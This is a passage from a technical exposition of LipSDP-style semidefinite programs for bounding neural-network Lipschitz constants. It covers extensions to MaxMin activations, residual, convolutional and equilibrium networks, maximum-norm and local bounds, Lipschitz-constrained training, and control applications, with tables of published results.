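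| Hidden neurons | Converted LipSDP-Neuron | Program for the maximum norm | LiPopt | Naive product in the maximum norm | Exact or sampled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 182.9 | 142.2 | 180.4 | 411.9 | 134.8 (exact) |
| 16 | 246.4 | 185.2 | 259.4 | 578.5 | 175.2 (exact) |
| 64 | 352.0 | 287.6 | 510.0 | 1,207.7 | 253.9 (sampled) |
| 256 | 520.5 | 425.0 | 1,011.7 | 2,697.4 | 307.0 (sampled) |

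Multiplying a LipSDP bound by √n converts it to a bound in the maximum norm, which is 22 to 33 per cent larger than the bound from a program built for that norm. The converted bound is 36 to 41 per cent above the exact value where one is available, whereas the Euclidean bound was almost exact. It is still far below the naive product in the maximum norm, and below LiPopt for all but the smallest network. A user who already has a LipSDP bound can check whether the converted bound is small enough before setting up another program.

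The naive bound loosens much more when the norm changes from Euclidean to maximum. It is 1.6 to 2.4 times the largest sampled gradient in the Euclidean norm, and 3.1 to 8.8 times in the maximum norm. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why GloRo, a training method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that relies on the naive bound, works for Euclidean perturbations but not for the maximum norm.

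## Other activations, architectures, norms and uses in training

We can extend LipSDP to other kinds of network and other norms by separately replacing the activation inequality, the claimed bound or the layer equations in its proof. If we let the weights vary as well, the same matrix inequality becomes a constraint on training.

### Activations that act on groups of neurons

MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger input, then the smaller. GroupSort sorts groups of any fixed size. The Householder activation has a unit vector v for each group. It keeps the part of the group's input perpendicular to v and replaces the component along v with its absolute value. For v = (1, −1)/√2, this is MaxMin. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants like these activations because, unlike ReLU, they preserve the length of the gradient.

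A single MaxMin neuron does not satisfy the slope inequality for any interval [α, β]. When the pair's inputs go from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the first output rises from 0 to 1 although the first input does not change. With Δ = 0 and Δφ = 1, the inequality becomes −2 ≥ 0 for every α and β, which is false.

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* uses two facts about the whole group instead. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, because it preserves their lengths and can only increase their inner product. Sorting also preserves the sum of a vector's entries. For example, if a pair's inputs change from (3, 1) to (0, 2), the sorted outputs change from (3, 1) to (2, 0). The input change (−3, 1) has squared length 10, the output change (−1, −1) has squared length 2, and the entries of each change add up to −2.

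For one group, let Δ and Δφ be the vectors of input and output changes, and let s and r be their sums. Since s = r, the following holds for every λ ≥ 0 and for γ, ν and τ of either sign:

λ(‖Δ‖² − ‖Δφ‖²) + γ(s² − r²) + 2ν(sr − r²) + 2τ(sr − s²) ≥ 0.

With J as the matrix of ones, T = λI + γJ, P = νJ and S = τJ, the matrix of this expression is

(T − 2S  P + S; P + S  −T − 2P).

It replaces the slope matrix in M, with one set of multipliers for each group. One of the last three multipliers is redundant, because s² − r² is the difference between the other two brackets. For a Householder activation, J becomes I − vvᵀ, since the activation leaves the part of its input perpendicular to v unchanged.

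The 2024 paper recommends setting ν and τ to zero. The conditions for different layers then separate, and a network with one hidden layer needs only

W₀ᵀTW₀ ⪯ ρI and W₁ᵀW₁ ⪯ T.

Suppose the two neurons of a MaxMin pair receive x and −x, and the network adds their outputs. The sum is |x| − |x| = 0 for every x, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0, but the naive product bound is 2. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, both conditions hold for ρ = 0, so the program finds the true constant. If γ is instead fixed at zero and each layer has a single λ, the program returns the naive product bound.

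In the paper's tests, setting ν = τ = 0 did not loosen the bound for feed-forward networks, but it can. Suppose a network has four neurons with inputs x, x, −x and −x, pairs the first two and the last two, and adds all four outputs. The network is again zero everywhere. With ν = τ = 0, the best bound is 4, which is valid but no better than the naive product. With ν = τ = 1 and λ = γ = 0, the expression for each pair is −2(s − r)², which is enough to prove a bound of 0.

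The next table shows Euclidean Lipschitz bounds from the 2024 paper for MaxMin networks trained on MNIST with adversarial examples. The ReLU column comes from running LipSDP on the networks after rewriting MaxMin with ReLU neurons.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Largest sampled gradient | Group constraints | Rewritten with ReLU | Naive product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
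| 1 × 128 | 55.44 | 70.87 | 72.18 | 80.02 |
| 4 × 64 | 232.2 | 386.8 | 623.4 | 520.7 |
| 7 × 64 | 257.6 | 722.3 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 17 × 64 | 523.9 | 22,842 | – | 84,384 |

The formal Lipschitz constant of a MaxMin network is the largest norm of the weight product over all choices of whether each pair swaps or keeps its order. For the smallest network this constant is 22.02, and the bound is 2.6 per cent larger. At 17 hidden layers the bound is about 44 times the sampled gradient, though the sampling may account for part of that gap. The rewriting gave worse bounds than the naive product in the deeper networks. It was also slower, taking 1,426 seconds instead of 116 for seven hidden layers.

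One published result must be wrong. For a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained against maximum-norm attacks, the paper lists a Euclidean Lipschitz bound of 64.06. A valid upper bound cannot be below the sampled gradient, which is 68.40.

### Residual and equilibrium networks

A residual network adds each block's output to its input:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Gₖφ(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, l,  f(x) = xₗ.

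Let δₖ be the change in the activation outputs of block k. The neurons of block k see every earlier block, so their inputs change by Wₖ(δ₀ + G₁δ₁ + … + Gₖ₋₁δₖ₋₁). For two blocks, the matrices that extract the neurons' input changes and the output change are

A = (W₁ 0 0; W₂ W₂G₁ 0) and C = (I G₁ G₂).

B and the general formula for M stay the same. The formula works with the slope matrix for ReLU and with the group matrix for MaxMin.

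The function f(x) = x − ReLU(x) shows the gain. The usual product bound for a block is 1 + ‖G‖‖W‖, which is 2 here. With a for the change in x and b for the change in ReLU(x), the identity

a² − (a − b)² = 2b(a − b) + b²

proves a bound of 1, which is the true constant.

Because each block depends on all earlier ones, M is no longer block-tridiagonal, and the decompositions that speed up LipSDP for deep networks do not apply directly. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* reports that the computation took 4,629 seconds for a residual MaxMin network with 8 layers of 128 neurons, against 219 seconds for a plain one of the same size. The residual network's bound was 17.68, compared with a naive product of 34.90 and a sampled gradient of 7.82. Here ν and τ do matter, since setting both to zero in a smaller network raised the bound from 29.75 to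 33.04.

A deep equilibrium model replaces the sequence of layers with the equation z = φ(Wz + Ux + b), whose solution z is the hidden vector. The output is W_out z plus a constant. If z changes by d and x by a, the neurons' inputs change by Wd + Ua, and the rest of the argument is the same as before. For example, the solution of z = ReLU(z/2 + x) is z = 2x when x is positive. The condition with multiplier t is ρ ≥ t²/(t − 1), which is smallest at t = 2 and gives the bound √4 = 2, which is exact. The equation must have exactly one solution for every x, and this has to be checked separately.

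### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of a signal or image. We can write it as an ordinary weight matrix and run LipSDP on the result, but the matrix is enormous and repetitive. For example, a layer that turns 32 channels of 28 × 28 pixels into 32 others with 3 × 3 filters has 9,216 weights, but its matrix has 25,088 rows and columns, or about 629 million entries. At most about 7.2 million of these are nonzero, all copies of the 9,216 weights. M also has a row for each of the 25,088 neurons.

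Control theory offers a condition for one position that covers all of them. Consider the filter yₜ = uₜ + uₜ₋₁, with u starting from zero. Suppose numbers ρ and p ≥ 0 satisfy

yₜ² − ρuₜ² + p(uₜ² − uₜ₋₁²) ≤ 0 for all values of uₜ and uₜ₋₁.

When we add this inequality over all positions, the terms with p cancel except for one that is nonnegative, so Σyₜ² ≤ ρΣuₜ². With p = 2 and ρ = 4, the left-hand side of the inequality at each position is −(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)², which is never positive, so the filter has Lipschitz constant at most 2. The proof involves two variables however long the signal is. For 1,000 samples, the exact constant is just under 2.

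The stored value uₜ₋₁ is called the state of the filter, and for larger filters the number p becomes an unknown matrix. The neurons' inequalities enter as before, with multipliers that are the same at every position. This restricts the choice of multipliers, but the size of the condition then depends only on the number of channels and the filter size, not on the image size. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* describes this approach, which its first author and others developed in 2023, and explains how to insert the group matrix for MaxMin networks.

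### Bounds in the maximum norm

For a network with one output, we can also bound |f(x) − f(y)| by a multiple of ‖x − y‖∞, the largest change in any input entry. Comparing two class scores fits this form, because their difference is a single output. The condition ‖δ₀‖∞ ≤ 1 consists of one quadratic inequality per input, 1 − δ₀ᵢ² ≥ 0, and each gets its own multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0. The stacked vector gains a constant entry 1. For one hidden layer and slopes in [0, 1], the matrix is

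| | 1 | δ₀ | δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Σμᵢ − 2ρ | 0 | W₁ |
| **δ₀** | 0 | −diag(μ) | W₀ᵀT |
| **δ₁** | W₁ᵀ | TW₀ | −2T |

If it has no positive eigenvalue, multiplying by the vector (1, δ₀, δ₁) on both sides gives

2W₁δ₁ + Σμᵢ(1 − δ₀ᵢ²) + 2δ₁ᵀT(W₀δ₀ − δ₁) ≤ 2ρ.

The sum and the activation term are nonnegative, so W₁δ₁ ≤ ρ whenever no input changes by more than 1. Scaling extends this to changes of any size. The bound is now ρ rather than √ρ.

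For f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), take μ = (2, 1), T = 1/3 and ρ = 3. With d for the neuron's output change, the quadratic form of the matrix with its sign changed is

2(δ₀₁ − d/3)² + (δ₀₂ − d/3)² + (d − 3)²/3,

so 3 is a valid bound. It is exact, because raising both inputs by 1 can raise the output by 3. Converting the Euclidean constant √5 instead gives √2 · √5 ≈ 3.16.

The conversion loosens the bound more in deeper networks. For a MaxMin network with seven hidden layers of 128 neurons, *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* reports a bound of 10,164 from the maximum-norm program and a converted bound of 19,996. The largest sampled value was 2,497.

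### Bounds that hold only in a region

Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, tightened LipSDP by restricting the inputs to a box and giving each neuron its own slope interval in M, as Xu and Sivaranjani later did for a ball. To find the range of each neuron's input, they passed the box through the network layer by layer, bounding each activation above and below by a straight line. For a ReLU neuron that is active throughout the box, the inequality becomes −2λ(Δφ − Δ)² ≥ 0, so the solver can treat the neuron as linear. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, the bound fell from 14.38 for all inputs to 6.75 for a box around one image, and the certified change per pixel rose from 0.028 to 0.059. Because the bound depends on the size of the box, they searched by bisection for the largest box that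 could be certified using the bound computed for that box.

### Training with the inequality

To make a network robust by design, we can treat the weights as unknowns too. Pauli and colleagues keep the matrix inequality convex by fixing T and setting α = 0. A Schur complement then moves W₁ᵀW₁ into an extra row, which gives the equivalent condition

(−ρI  βW₀ᵀT  0; βTW₀  −2T  W₁ᵀ; 0  W₁  −I) ⪯ 0.

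This is linear in ρ, W₀ and W₁. For α > 0, the term −2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ remains, so the permitted weights no longer form a convex set.

For a single neuron f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), the true Lipschitz constant is at most 1 when |vw| ≤ 1, which is not a convex region. With T = t and ρ = 1, the condition becomes

t²w² + v² ≤ 2t.

This is an ellipse inside the region, touching its boundary where w = 1/√t and v = √t. For t = 1 it excludes the pair w = 10, v = 0.1, although that neuron also has Lipschitz constant 1. Fixing T therefore limits which weights training can reach. Pauli and colleagues take T from a LipSDP run on a network they have already trained in the ordinary way.

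Their training scheme keeps two copies of the weights. One copy follows the training loss and the other satisfies the matrix inequality. Each round has three steps:

1. Gradient descent lowers the loss of the first copy, with a penalty for moving away from the second.
2. A semidefinite program moves the second copy close to the first while satisfying the inequality. It either minimises ρ at the same time or holds ρ at a value the user has chosen.
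3. An update of the penalty terms pushes the copies together.

When the user fixes ρ, the second copy satisfies the bound after every round but the first may not, so the second is the one to deploy. The loss is not convex, and Pauli and colleagues do not prove that the scheme converges.

They tested the version that minimises ρ on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, with one hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons.

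| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Matrix inequality | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The scheme cut the bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it took 45 times as long. The semidefinite program has an unknown for each of the network's 10,300 weights, whereas checking the finished network with LipSDP involves only 51 unknowns.

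Yin and Lesage-Landry avoid the non-convex loss for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. They start from a trained network and fix the output weights, T, and the activation pattern, which records which neurons are active at which training points. Each neuron's output at a training point is then either zero or linear in its incoming weights, so the squared error is convex in those weights. Linear inequalities preserve the activation pattern, and the matrix inequality is also linear. A solver can therefore find the global optimum of this restricted problem.

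They then alternate between running LipSDP to improve T for the current weights and solving the convex problem to improve the weights for the current T. The objective, the squared error plus a multiple of ρ, never rises, because the current solution remains feasible in each step. Yin and Lesage-Landry conclude that the method converges to a minimum, but they prove only that the objective values converge, and the result may depend on the activation pattern of the starting network. The convex problem also has one linear inequality for every pair of neuron and training point, or 100,000 for 100 neurons and 1,000 points.

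They tested networks with 100 neurons on regression tasks and measured the error on clean and attacked inputs. Their method had the lowest median error at all attack strengths on some datasets and from some starting networks, including every starting network on the machine dataset. Continuing with the scheme of Pauli and colleagues from the same starting networks did not achieve this.

### Layers that satisfy the inequality by construction

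Instead of enforcing the inequality during training, we can write the weights as functions of free parameters so that the inequality always holds. Ordinary gradient descent then works without a semidefinite solver. The sandwich layer, which Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced in 2023, has the form

f(x) = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. To get such matrices, we can take any matrix of full rank and make its rows orthonormal. For slopes in [0, 1], set T = Ψ² and ρ = 1. If the input changes by a and the activation outputs by d, the quadratic form of −M is

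‖a − √2 BᵀΨd‖²,

which is never negative. The layer therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1 for all parameter values, and so does a stack of such layers. Multiplying the output by L gives any other bound.

With one neuron, A = cos θ and B = sin θ, so the weights are w = √2 sin θ/ψ and v = √2 ψ cos θ. As θ varies, they trace the ellipse t²w² + v² = 2t with t = ψ². Training ψ changes t and moves the weights between ellipses, so T is no longer fixed.

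A similar construction works for residual layers. Araujo and co-authors, also in 2023, used

f(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b),

with a diagonal T satisfying T ⪰ WᵀW. We can meet this condition for any W without zero columns by setting each diagonal entry of T to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW. With d for the change in the activation outputs, the squared input change minus the squared output change is 4aᵀWT⁻¹d − 4dᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹d. The neurons' inequalities make the first term at least 4dᵀT⁻¹d, and T ⪰ WᵀW makes the second no larger than that in size. The layer again has constant at most 1.

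### Uses in feedback control

A Lipschitz bound can be too coarse for a feedback loop because it limits the size of the controller's reaction but not its direction. Suppose the state of a system follows x₊ = 1.2x + f(x), where x₊ is the next state and f is the controller. If f(x) = −0.8x, the state is multiplied by 0.4 at each step. If we know only that f has Lipschitz constant 0.8 and f(0) = 0, f could also be +0.8x, which would double the state at each step, so we can't prove that the loop is stable.

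Hashemi and colleagues therefore use the matrix inequality without computing a Lipschitz constant. For a system x₊ = Ax + Bf(x) at rest at zero, they look for a positive definite matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx never increases. The change in V is a quadratic expression in x and f(x), so it can replace the Lipschitz condition in the proof. It is linear in P, and the solver can choose P and the neurons' multipliers together. (Their printed matrix has PB off the diagonal where the expansion of V(x₊) gives AᵀPB.)

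Their example is an unstable two-dimensional system. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. They found a certificate for states with entries up to 0.669 in size, which gives an ellipse that the state never leaves. The original controller was designed for entries up to 5, so the proof covers only a small part of its range.

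The Lipschitz bound itself is part of a safety argument by Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. Their network reads 84 measurements and sets heating and cooling targets for eight zones of a simulated building every ten minutes. They want to prove that temperatures starting between 20 and 26 °C stay there. The argument has three steps:

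1. Record many states of the building and the temperatures that followed.
2. Calculate a buffer r, the most by which the next temperatures can differ between any state and the nearest recorded one.
3. Check that every recorded next temperature is at least r inside the 20–26 °C band.

LipSDP computes the network's constant L, which appears in one of the four terms of r, the product L_u · L · ε, where ε is the distance to the nearest recorded state and L_u is the sensitivity of the temperatures to the targets. A tighter L reduces the buffer. Ziadi and colleagues report a margin of 2.003 °C, so r is about 1 °C and the largest usable value is 3 °C.

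L is the only constant in r that has a proof. The other sensitivities are the largest ratios in the recorded data, so they may be too small. Each distance ε is the largest gap between a recorded state and its nearest recorded neighbour, so a small ε does not show that the data cover all states. For example, the points 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1 give ε = 0.1, but the point 5 is 4.9 away from the nearest of them.

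The simulation results also conflict with the certificate. If the guarantee held all year, temperatures would stay within the band once all zones were inside it. But under the certified controller, at least one zone was outside the band in 15.4 per cent of the time steps in the simulated year. The guarantee therefore can't cover all the conditions of that year, however accurate the LipSDP bound is.
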